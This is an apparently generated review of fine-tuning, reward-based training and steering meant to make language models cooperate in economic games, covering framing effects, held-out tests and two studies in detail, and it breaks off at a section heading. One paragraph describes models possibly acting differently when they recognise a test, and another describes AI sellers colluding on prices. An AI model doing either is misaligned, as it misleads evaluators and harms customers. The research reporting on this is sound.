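# Fine-tuning and activation steering for cooperation that holds across contexts

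## What a cooperative disposition is and how its stability is tested

Language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies now run them as agents that negotiate prices, divide work or deal with other companies' software on somebody's behalf. Many of these dealings are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Researchers have tried two main ways of getting models to cooperate in such situations. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, for instance on games or examples of good choices. Activation steering leaves the model unchanged and adds numbers to its internal calculations while it runs.

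A cooperative disposition is a tendency to cooperate that comes from the model itself, not from instructions in the current prompt. It should persist when the game's story, stakes or opponent changes. Fine-tuning and activation steering can each raise the share of cooperative moves in the game used in an experiment, but that alone doesn't show that the model has such a disposition. Most of the research uses small games from economics, where cooperation is easy to count.

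### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the payoffs below (your points first), defecting earns you one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

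Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both players get 1, though they would each get 3 if both cooperated. Game theorists call the four payoffs temptation (T, here 4), reward (R, 3), punishment (P, 1) and sucker's payoff (S, 0). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the same dilemma. For repeated play, they usually also require 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation yields more than taking turns exploiting each other.

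Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in early 1950 they persuaded colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Repetition matters because players can then react to each other's earlier moves. In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited colleagues to enter computer strategies in a tournament of this iterated version. The winner was tit-for-tat, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as cooperating first and then repeating whatever the partner did last.

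Ten rounds are enough to show tit-for-tat's strengths. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 30 points each. A constant defector who meets tit-for-tat earns 4 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 13. Tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and finishes with 9. The defector wins the match but earns less than half of what it would have earned through mutual cooperation. Against a player who always cooperates, the same defector earns 40 points and the cooperator earns 0.

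A selfish opponent can keep gaining at the expense of a constant cooperator, whereas tit-for-tat loses out once and then stops cooperating. Researchers therefore usually aim for reciprocity, which means cooperating only with those who cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, notes that few people would deploy an agent that anyone could exploit.

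If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they fall into alternating retaliation and average 2 points a round instead of 3, so theorists often prefer versions that sometimes forgive a defection. Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable in the last round. A player who knows that the game ends after ten rounds can cooperate nine times, defect in the tenth and score 31 points against it. If both players expect a defection in the last round, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. This argument is called backward induction. Tit-for-tat also poses a measurement problem that matters for the rest of this report, because it makes the same moves as a constant cooperator unless the partner defects.

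### Six other games

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a hare alone. Both do best by cooperating, and the only reason for either not to is doubt that the other will. In chicken, two drivers head toward each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and both do worst if neither does.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Members can pay into a fund, the experimenter doubles it, and everyone gets an equal share whether they paid or not. In a group of four, each unit paid in brings its contributor half a unit back. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, and then neither gets anything. Students typically offer about 40% and usually reject offers below 30%. In the trust game, the first player may send money to the second, the experimenter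 multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. The multiplier is usually three, according to Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) in *Economic Games*.

These games measure different things. Giving in the dictator game shows generosity, since the recipient makes no decision. Choosing the stag in the stag hunt requires only confidence in the partner, not generosity.

### Ability, tendency and the prompt

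The Cooperative AI Foundation separates capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. A disposition is a propensity, so a model may be able to explain tit-for-tat perfectly and still defect from the first round. Understanding other agents and communicating with them are capabilities, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists both among the things cooperation needs.

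A model's strategic ability does not determine its disposition to cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found them much alike in coordination and depth of strategic reasoning, but very different in how often they cooperated. A model too weak to notice that it would gain by defecting will also look cooperative, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that this sort of cooperation could give false reassurance.

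Why not simply write "cooperate with cooperators" into the prompt? For many purposes that may do. But the people who worry about conflict between AI systems have in mind situations where the prompt is silent, or where its author wants an advantage over the other side. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* comes from a group that works on preventing extreme suffering, including suffering that results from conflict. Its argument is that developers can train models in only a limited set of contexts and yet need good propensities to carry over to contexts they cannot train on. Spite and punitiveness are among the traits it singles out. (Threats are a related worry, and one proposed remedy is a surrogate goal, a harmless substitute target for whoever makes the threat.)

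Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, identify underspecified training signals as one source of problems. For example, ten rounds of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma are equally consistent with a player who reciprocates and one who always cooperates, so training on them cannot determine which the model becomes.

Forethought's *The importance of AI character* argues that stable dispositions in AI systems will affect the risk of global conflict. It also considers the objection that competitive pressure will eliminate whatever dispositions developers choose today. This is a serious objection to making AI systems cooperative, but it is strongest against exploitable agents, which cost their owners money. A reciprocator loses little to a defector and earns more with other reciprocators, so it has a better chance of surviving.

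### How researchers change a model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers collect example inputs with the outputs they want and adjust the weights to make those outputs more probable. The outputs can come from people or from a formula. For example, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) computes the choice that maximizes a given utility function and trains the model to make it.

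Reinforcement learning does not need a correct answer in advance. The model makes a move, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring moves more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on how moves are scored. If the score is the model's own payoff in a single prisoner's dilemma against a fixed opponent, training pushes it towards defection. This is one reason to use a moral reward, which follows an explicit rule about actions or consequences.

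Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many experimenters use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes a large grid of the model's weights, W, and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin grids are 16 numbers wide, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in W. Removing the trained add-on, called an adapter, restores the original model.

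Steering changes a model's activations instead of its weights. As the model processes text, each layer computes an activation, h, for each word or piece of a word. The activation is a list of numbers, often thousands long. Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is a steering vector, a direction that researchers have linked to the behaviour they want, and α sets the strength of the change.

### How untrained and unsteered models behave

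Here "untrained" means not trained specifically for cooperation. In Affonso's tests, which labeled the actions with neutral letters such as J and F, untrained models cooperated between 1.5% of the time (OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano) and 71.5% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6). One chart in the paper labels these as prisoner's dilemma rates, but another counts trials from all the cooperation games. People playing a single prisoner's dilemma cooperate about 37% of the time.

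Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average cooperation rate, but that average depends heavily on its opponents. It cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after a defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. Since it nearly always opened with cooperation, those rates imply roughly 94% cooperation over ten rounds against a constant cooperator and 14% against a constant defector. The opponents also differed between models. Affonso tested nine larger models only against fixed strategies, with one trial per pairing and game, while 16 mostly smaller ones also played each other. The choice of opponents does not explain GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation, because it cooperated in just 2.1% of rounds even after its opponent had cooperated.

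Average cooperation rates also obscure changes in the final round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through round nine, but its rate fell to zero in round ten, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in that round.

Wording also greatly changes how much a single model cooperates. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) compared a business meeting between chief executives with a conversation between friends who want a compromise, in four games with the payoffs held fixed. The friendly story raised cooperation by an average of about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They calibrated this figure using rates read off published charts from Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari's study of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, rather than running a new experiment, and deliberately shrank every difference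 by 30%. Without the shrinkage, the average is about 0.44. The effect varied widely between games. GPT-4's cooperation rose from 0% to 98.7% in the prisoner's dilemma but did not change in a game where cooperating was already the selfish choice.

Those models are old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of a known game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Across 15 models, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma stories ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time on average. GPT-5 Nano, which almost always defected in Affonso's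 games, cooperated 49% of the time with the stories. Wording was not the only difference, though, because here it played a single round against a copy of itself.

### The ladder of tests

Because the baselines are so unsteady, a rise in cooperation on the training game is little evidence of a stable cooperative disposition. Showing one requires a held-out test, which uses wordings, opponents, games or tasks that were not used in training or in building the steering vector. There are seven kinds of held-out test, with the first six ordered roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

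| Test | What the experimenter changes |
|---|---|
| New action labels | The names or order of the options |
| New framings | The story, roles and wording, with the payoffs fixed |
| New payoffs | The numbers, with or without keeping the dilemma |
| New opponents | The strategy, model or person on the other side |
| New games | The structure of the incentives, as from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt |
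| Tasks that are not games | The whole setting, with no payoff table in sight |
| Contrary instructions | The prompt, which now tells the model to be selfish or to win |

To pass these tests, a model should make the same choices under new labels and stories, but a reciprocator should stop cooperating when it meets a defector. Consistency is also not good in itself. GPT-3.5 was the most consistent of the three models in the framing comparison, mostly because it cooperated little under either story.

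The labels on the options matter because a model may have learned to favour the word "cooperate" rather than the act. The order of the options matters too. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the list in games where two players had to pick the same option, success fell by 10.5 percentage points on average.

A fair test of framing must keep the underlying game the same. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues require that each renamed action match one original action and that every combination of choices keep its original payoffs. Small changes in wording can have very large effects even when the game stays the same. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 plain and descriptive versions of the same strategic persona, and its cooperation with a copy of itself fell from 98.2% to 23.0%. Changing the framing of the game changed cooperation by at most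 19 points.

Scaling the payoffs is the cleanest test, because multiplying them all by the same positive constant leaves the game mathematically unchanged. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by each of ten constants from 0.01 to 1,000. The gap between a model's highest and lowest cooperation rate was 0.08 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for Grok 4.20, which mostly defected at the smallest stakes and cooperated at ordinary ones.

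Testing a model only against a few simple programs, such as tit-for-tat, can make its cooperation look more stable than it is. The rewritten persona shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points when the model played four fixed strategies, and by 75 points when it played a copy of itself. The shift was presumably larger against the copy because each player's defections gave the other a reason to defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, but the effect shrank with DeepSeek-V3.2.

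How much a model cooperates in one game is a poor guide to how much it will cooperate in a new one. In GT-HarmBench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 18% in the prisoner's dilemma and 85% in the stag hunt, while GPT-5.2 scored 59% and 31%.

Tasks outside games are the hardest to score and probably the most important. The Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that we can learn much from toy games about advanced agents in real settings, partly because the classic games appear in training data and partly because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Cobben and colleagues had another model search the written reasoning of ten models for signs that recognising a test had changed their choices. It flagged only 0.34% of cases, which is somewhat reassuring, but the search could catch only what the models wrote down.

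Instructing a model to act against a tendency seems the most direct way to test whether the tendency comes from the model or the prompt, but the instruction can have the opposite of its intended effect. Han and colleagues told some players "You are selfish" and others "You are cooperative". For reasons that are unknown, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every scale of payoffs, and all five models in the study did so when no payoff exceeded 1. Before claiming that trained cooperation survives an instruction to be selfish, an experimenter must check that the instruction makes the original model more selfish.

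## Supervised fine-tuning on choices computed from a utility function

Supervised fine-tuning needs a correct answer for every example, but people disagree about which answer is correct in a social dilemma. Economists get around this by writing what an agent cares about as a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, and computing which choice scores highest. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Wei Lu, Amit Dhanda, Daniel Chen and Christian Hansen fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on such choices to produce a self-interested agent and a "moral" agent. They tested both on games and tasks that were not in the training data.

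The training recipe has stayed the same since the first version in July 2025. The January 2026 draft added tests on standard safety benchmarks, and the newest version, from February 2026, added a comparison with GPT-4o prompted to be selfish or moral.

### From a formula to 400 examples

The training game is a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. Neither player knows which role they will have, so a strategy must specify a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. If 1 means cooperate and 0 means defect, a reciprocator's strategy is 1|1|0 and a constant defector's is 0|0|0.

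The best first move depends on what the other player will do, so the agent assumes fixed cooperation rates of 33% for players moving first, 28% for players responding to cooperation and 11% for players responding to defection. These rates match what 112 people in an earlier experiment guessed about each other, and are close to how those people played (30%, 31% and 6%).

The self-interested agent, *homo economicus*, maximizes its own expected payoff under those beliefs. The moral agent, *homo moralis*, follows a formula that the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull published in 2013:

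utility = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

The second term is a version of Kant's question, "What if everyone acted this way?" The weight κ (kappa) sets how much the term counts, and Lu and colleagues chose 0.5.

One of the paper's examples has T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. A selfish second mover always defects, since 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. A selfish first mover expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 points from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting. The self-interested answer is therefore 1|0|0. With the same payoffs and beliefs, the moral formula gives 1|1|0.

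The training data for each agent came from 400 generated sets of payoffs. Of these, 320 were limited to cases where the right answer differed from what an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality would choose. Each example contained a description of the agent's goals, the game, and a model answer that worked through the arithmetic before giving the three digits. OpenAI's fine-tuning service then trained the agents on these examples. Other researchers have also used supervised training on threat scenarios.

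### Why the moral agent is not a reciprocator

The moral formula has an odd consequence, which is easiest to see when both players move at once. Take T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, and let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. With κ = 0.5, the two moves score as follows:

- Cooperate: 0.5 × [45p + 10(1 − p)] + 0.5 × 45 = 27.5 + 17.5p
- Defect: 0.5 × [90p + 15(1 − p)] + 0.5 × 15 = 15 + 37.5p

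Cooperating scores higher only when p, the probability that the other player cooperates, is below 0.625. The moral agent therefore cooperates with someone who is sure to defect (27.5 versus 15) and defects against someone who is sure to cooperate (52.5 versus 45), which is the opposite of what a reciprocator does.

This happens because the moral term does not depend on what the other player is likely to do. It gives cooperation a fixed advantage of 30 points, the gap between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting. The selfish term gives defection an advantage of only 5 points against a defector but 45 against a cooperator. The agent therefore has more incentive to defect when it expects its partner to cooperate.

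These payoffs don't meet the usual condition for repeated play, 2R > T + S. An agent that could randomize would do so here, and would still cooperate less as p rose. With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the same agent always cooperates, even if it is certain the other player will defect. So depending on the payoffs, *homo moralis* can exploit cooperators or be exploited by defectors. In the sequential game it often plays 1|1|0 and looks like a reciprocator, but its formula has no term for rewarding kindness or punishing unkindness.

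The difference is clear in the sequential version of the 90, 45, 15, 10 game. Under the training beliefs, the formula's best strategy is 0|0|1, which means defecting when moving first, defecting after cooperation and cooperating after defection. This reverses tit-for-tat (1|1|0). It scores 39.91, just ahead of 1|0|0 at 39.89, while tit-for-tat scores only 33.68. A variant of the moral agent without "identity cues" played exactly 0|0|1 in this game every time. It's hard to see why a model that had only learned to be nice would do that, so this is probably the best evidence in the paper that training taught GPT-4o something about the formula. The main version of the agent followed the formula less closely, cooperating 90% of the time when moving first, 32% after cooperation and 38% after defection.

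### Trust and ultimatum games

Each model played 18 test games in 50 separate sessions. The games were six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games, each with different payoffs. The trust and ultimatum games were simplified so that each player chose between two options. All the models got the same prompt, which told them to maximize their points, so any difference between them had to come from the weights.

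| Share of cases | People | Untrained GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** cooperates first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| **Trust game:** invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Returns money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| **Ultimatum game:** offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
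| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

In the training game, the self-interested agent stopped rewarding cooperation altogether. The moral agent's averages are close to those of GPT-4o without fine-tuning, which already cooperated almost whenever it could. The moral agent's behaviour changed mainly in the game just described, where mutual cooperation has a relatively low payoff.

The self-interested agent did worse on the held-out games. In the trust game it should always keep the money, but it returned the money 55% of the time. It also returned the money more often when keeping it was worth more. It did so in 24% to 40% of cases when keeping the money was worth 80 points, depending on the other payoffs, and in 66% to 82% when it was worth 90. The prompt may be one cause. In the version printed in the appendix, the second player chooses only if the first player picks RIGHT,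 but the payoffs listed for the second player's choice apply when the first player picks LEFT.

The ultimatum prompt has no such flaw, but neither agent followed its formula there. Refusing an offer left both players with 10 points, and every offer was worth more than that, so both formulas favour accepting. As the offer fell from 40 points to 15, the self-interested agent's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 0% and the moral agent's from 67% to 2%. Untrained GPT-4o still accepted the lowest offer 54% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model without this training, behaved more like *homo economicus* than the agent trained to do so. It accepted every offer and almost never proposed an equal split.

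The self-interested agent might have learned a rule about when to cooperate first, or simply to begin its answer with 1. It answered 1 for its first move in all 18 games, whatever the payoffs. LEFT and the digit 1 always meant cooperating in the training data, and in the test games they meant cooperating, investing or offering an equal split. Swapping the labels would show which it learned.

Prompting GPT-4o to be purely self-interested worked even less well than training. It still cooperated every time after cooperation, and its cooperation rate after defection rose from 2% to 34%. The paper concludes that prompts change surface behaviour without giving the model the underlying logic. This may be truer of GPT-4o than of models in general, because Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested prominent model families and found that prompting for rational decisions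 reduced their biases.

Before training, GPT-4o's cooperation depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. With instructions adapted for models, it cooperated after defection 2% of the time, which made it a near-perfect reciprocator. With the original instructions written for human subjects, that rate rose to 95%, and it cooperated almost unconditionally. The paper describes the two patterns as qualitatively similar, which is hard to accept if the question is whether an agent can be exploited. The same rewording would make a good held-out test for the trained agents.

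### Stated beliefs and estimated preferences

The models also had to guess what other players would do, and their choices often don't make sense given those guesses. The self-interested agent guessed that about half of players would cooperate if the first player cooperated, and that 46% would if the first player defected. Given those guesses, defecting first is more profitable in all six prisoner's dilemmas, but the agent always cooperated first. Even under the beliefs used in training, cooperating first was the best choice in only one of the six.

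Lu and colleagues suspect that their filter contributed to this result, because it included many games in which the self-interested agent should cooperate first, to set that agent apart from other types. The test format may also have contributed. They trained the agents to write out their calculations before answering, but the tests allowed only 20 characters, which was only enough for the answer.

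The moral agent's choices also didn't always match its formula. With T = 90, R = 55, P = 20 and S = 10, it guessed that 90% of first movers would cooperate and always rewarded their cooperation, even though exploiting them is the better plan under its formula given that belief.

A broader utility function, fitted to each agent's choices and stated beliefs, summarizes its behaviour. Besides κ, the function includes penalties for getting less than the other player (envy) and for getting more (guilt).

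| | Envy | Guilt | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Untrained GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Self-interested agent | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| *Its training target* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moral agent | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| *Its training target* | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The moral agent's κ rose most of the way to its target, but its guilt remained high, and the self-interested agent's κ moved in the wrong direction. The paper notes that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to act as it does, because the two halves of the formula are then nearly the same. It offers this as a possible explanation for the self-interested agent's result, but the explanation fits the moral agent better. In five of the six prisoner's dilemmas, the moral agent played 1|1|0 and guessed that about 90% of others would do the same at each step. Since its average behaviour in that game hardly differed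 from untrained GPT-4o's, much of the rise in κ may reflect a change in its guesses about others.

The estimates are also not very stable. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a later summary of the project by Chen, Hansen and Lu, gives GPT-4o before fine-tuning an envy of 0.18, about five times the earlier figure, and a κ indistinguishable from zero. Other researchers doubt that a single utility function describes a model well. Joshua Foster and a co-author estimated attitudes to risk in twelve models for *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. According to the abstract on their blog, Economist Writing Every Day, the preferences they measured failed tests of consistency across prompts.

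### Self-driving cars and price setting

Lu and colleagues then tested the agents on questions in a different format from the training data. In one set, a self-driving car must either kill its passengers or hit a group of pedestrians. Untrained GPT-4o and both trained agents always judged it moral to save the pedestrians, so we can't use these answers to tell what effect the training had.

The agents gave different answers when asked which car they would buy to ride in with a companion. On a scale from 0 to 100, the self-interested agent's willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives averaged 87.5 if the companion was a coworker and 20 if it was a relative. The moral agent averaged about 66 and 67. The paper interprets the first pattern as self-interest and the second as an impartial rule. But the self-interested agent would die in either case, and it had almost no interest in a car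 that protects its passengers (1.35 with a coworker and 0 with a relative), which is the car a selfish buyer should want. The spread of its answers suggests that nearly all were 0 or 100, so the average of 20 means that about one answer in five was 100. GPT-4o without fine-tuning was already fairly impartial, at 66 and 71.

In the second application, two copies of an agent sold competing products and set prices over 300 rounds. If each seller simply maximizes its own profit in a single round, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.93. One prompt stressed protecting long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and pointed out that lower prices sell more. The averages for the last 20 rounds of three runs were:

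| | Profit-protecting prompt | Exploratory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested agent | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral agent | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral agent colluded least, and its prices depended least on the prompt. This is good for customers, but the moral formula implies higher prices. The formula counts the seller's own profit, including what it would earn if both sellers charged the same price, which is highest at the monopoly price. With κ = 0.5, the formula gives a price of about 1.71 in this market, well above the ordinary competitive price. Under the exploratory prompt, the moral agent charged less than either of these prices. The formula doesn't include customers' welfare, so the low prices must have some other source. Perhaps training on text about morality and "the right thing to do" made the model act out a broader idea of decency.

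The same explanation might apply to the most surprising result in the newer versions. On StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to prompts designed to extract harmful content, GPT-4o scored 0.22 before fine-tuning and 0.84 after. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the moral training. But they compared the fine-tuned model with theFT-free GPT-4o and other existing models, so the gain could also come from fine-tuning itself. Testing a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 400 arithmetic problems would help to distinguish the two explanations.

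### What one game can teach

The experiments do show that 400 computed examples can change how a large model responds to the same prompt, and that the two sets of examples had different effects. Whether the model acquired the intended preferences is another question, and the data could hardly have answered it. In any prisoner's dilemma, a selfish second mover defects, so every training answer for the self-interested agent ended in 0|0 and only the first digit ever changed. In addition, all the examples used the same beliefs about the other player. An agent with a real utility function changes its choices when its expectations change, as at the 0.625 threshold, but the training data contained no case of this. More examples of the same kind would not have helped. The model needed other games, labels and beliefs. (Training with rewards in place of examples at least lets the partner's behaviour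 vary.)

The authors call the dataset deliberately small and the two agent types highly stylized, and they question whether results from simplified settings carry over to more complex or culturally varied ones. Because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o to be inoffensive and helpful, the authors think their fine-tuning only moved it within a narrow range of behaviour. They expect the method to work best where the task has a clear utility function and resembles the training game. In their later summary, Chen and colleagues add that a behavioural profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour beyond the games used to estimate it, and that much of this testing remains to be done.

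## Reinforcement learning with moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

The GPT-4o agents learned from worked examples. In reinforcement learning, a model can instead play rounds against a partner and learn from its scores. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used this method in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* to train a small language model on moral rewards, and later work of this kind builds on their experiments.

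Most developers align their models using preferences inferred from people's comparisons of outputs. The resulting values are implicit, so nobody can inspect them. Tennant and colleagues wanted to state the value explicitly, as a formula. They had already defined such formulas for simpler learning agents in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Those agents learned only from the game they played. A language model can process a description of a game it has never played, so a value learned in one game might carry over to another.

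They used Gemma2-2b-it, a 2024 Google model with about two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They chose it because many agents that run on people's own devices will probably use small models.

### Four rewards

The game was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (4, 3, 1 and 0). Let r be the agent's own payoff in a round and r′ its partner's payoff. Let v be 1 if the agent defects when its partner cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.

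| Agent | Reward for one round | Advantage of cooperating if the partner last cooperated | Advantage of cooperating if the partner last defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | r | −1 | −1 |
| **Penalty** | −3v | +3 | 0 |
| **Joint-payoff** | r + r′ | +2 | +2 |
| **Combined** | r − 3v | +2 | −1 |

The last two columns give the extra reward for cooperating instead of defecting. They don't depend on what the partner does in the current round, because with these payoffs defecting always gives the agent 1 more point and its partner 3 fewer.

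The paper calls the penalty reward deontological, after the school of ethics that judges actions by rules, and the joint-payoff reward utilitarian, after the school that judges them by total welfare. The rule here covers only half of reciprocity, since it forbids defecting against a cooperator but doesn't cover how to treat a defector. The joint-payoff reward favours cooperating with everyone, including someone who always defects, so an agent that learns it perfectly can be exploited. Only the combined reward makes tit-for-tat the best policy, because the penalty of 3 outweighs the 1 point gained by defecting.

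To compute the joint payoff reward, a developer has to know what the partner earned, which may be hard outside a laboratory. The penalty requires only a record of the partner's last move.

### One training cycle

Each round began with a prompt that contained the payoff table and labeled cooperation action1 and defection action2. It never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation or defection, because the researchers didn't want the model to repeat textbook answers. The prompt listed both players' actions from the previous round, asked which action would earn the highest possible score, and told the model to answer with one of the two labels and no reasoning. The model lost 6 points for any other answer.

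Each episode started from a randomly chosen pair of previous moves. In each round, the model chose a move, a program calculated the reward, and both players' moves went into the next prompt. An episode lasted five rounds against tit-for-tat, or three against a second model that was also learning, and the program updated the model's weights at the end. Training ran for 1,000 episodes, which made 5,000 rounds against tit-for-tat. The researchers used LoRA to train about 5% as many parameters as the original model has, on a single graphics processor, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

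The update rule was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes moves that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely, in small steps. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) kept the steps small by removing the incentive to change a move's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. If the model cooperated with a probability of 0.30 and cooperation scored well, raising that probability above 0.36 in one update would not improve the training objective. Language model training often also penalizes the model for drifting too far from its original outputs.

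Because the training prompt included only each player's previous move, it could describe just four situations: both players had cooperated, both had defected, only the model had defected, or only its opponent had defected. A new opponent can only change how often each situation comes up.

The team also tried letters, digits and random strings as labels for the actions, but chose action1 and action2 because they gave the most stable training. In about one in six early runs, the model never produced a legal answer, and the team excluded those runs from the analysis.

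### Why the selfish agent defected against tit-for-tat

The selfish agent ended up defecting nearly 100% of the time, although constant defection earns much less than cooperation over a whole match against tit-for-tat. This happened because the reward covered only the current round. The reward formulas contain no later payoffs, and the training software didn't add any. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, which documents a slightly earlier version of the library the team used, describes a single score for each pair of prompt and response. Each response was just one label, so each move got credit only for its own round. Tit-for-tat retaliated in the next round, under a new prompt, where defecting again earned 1 point more than cooperating.

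Tennant and colleagues describe constant defection as a Nash equilibrium against tit-for-tat, but this is true only for players who care little about future rounds. A player who defects once and then cooperates to restore mutual cooperation gains 1 point now and loses 3 in the next round. Cooperation is therefore the better reply to tit-for-tat whenever the next round counts for more than a third as much as the current one. The experiment shows what a learner picks up from payoffs when it is scored one round at a time, and a learner rewarded for the whole match could learn a different strategy.

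The moral rewards overcame this short horizon by making cooperation immediately rewarding. The penalty agent learned to almost never defect against cooperators. It also learned to cooperate in general, although its reward gave it no reason to cooperate with a defector. The joint-payoff agent reached steady mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat.

The combined agent also avoided defecting against cooperators, but it cooperated only about half the time. A perfect tit-for-tat player would do the same in this setup, so that rate isn't necessarily a compromise between greed and morality. Two tit-for-tat players who start from random previous moves cooperate throughout in a quarter of episodes, defect throughout in another quarter, and take turns cooperating in the remaining half, so they cooperate 50% of the time on average. The combined agent may therefore have been the best reciprocator of the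 four, even though it cooperated less than the other two agents with a moral reward.

When two models learned at the same time, the selfish and penalty agents behaved much as before, and the joint-payoff and combined agents defected slightly more. (Opponent shaping, which trains an agent to take account of what its partner will learn, is a separate approach.)

### Partly reversing a selfish policy

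Developers will sometimes need to correct a model that has already learned to be selfish. To simulate this, the researchers trained agents on their own payoffs for 500 episodes, then switched the reward to the penalty or the joint payoff for another 500.

Both switches made the agents more cooperative, though less so than 1,000 episodes of moral training alone. The switched agents had only half as much moral training, so their earlier selfishness may not have caused the gap. A control group with 500 episodes of moral training and no selfish phase would have shown whether it did.

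The penalty in particular may work slowly on a committed defector, because it applies only if the partner has just cooperated, and tit-for-tat soon stops cooperating with an agent that always defects. Given the random starting moves, such an agent would face a cooperative previous move in only about one round in five. In the other four, the penalty reward is zero whatever it does. The joint payoff rewards cooperation in every round, but the agent that switched to it had very uneven rewards from run to run. Tennant and colleagues suspect that this was because the joint-payoff policy is slower to learn in the first place.

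According to the paper, the switched agents later played much like the purely moral ones in tests. But an appendix reports a difference on a prompt that mentioned a partner's last move but gave no payoffs. The agent that switched to the penalty returned defection more often than chance, as the selfish agent did, while the agent that switched to the joint payoff returned cooperation.

### Three possible explanations for good behaviour

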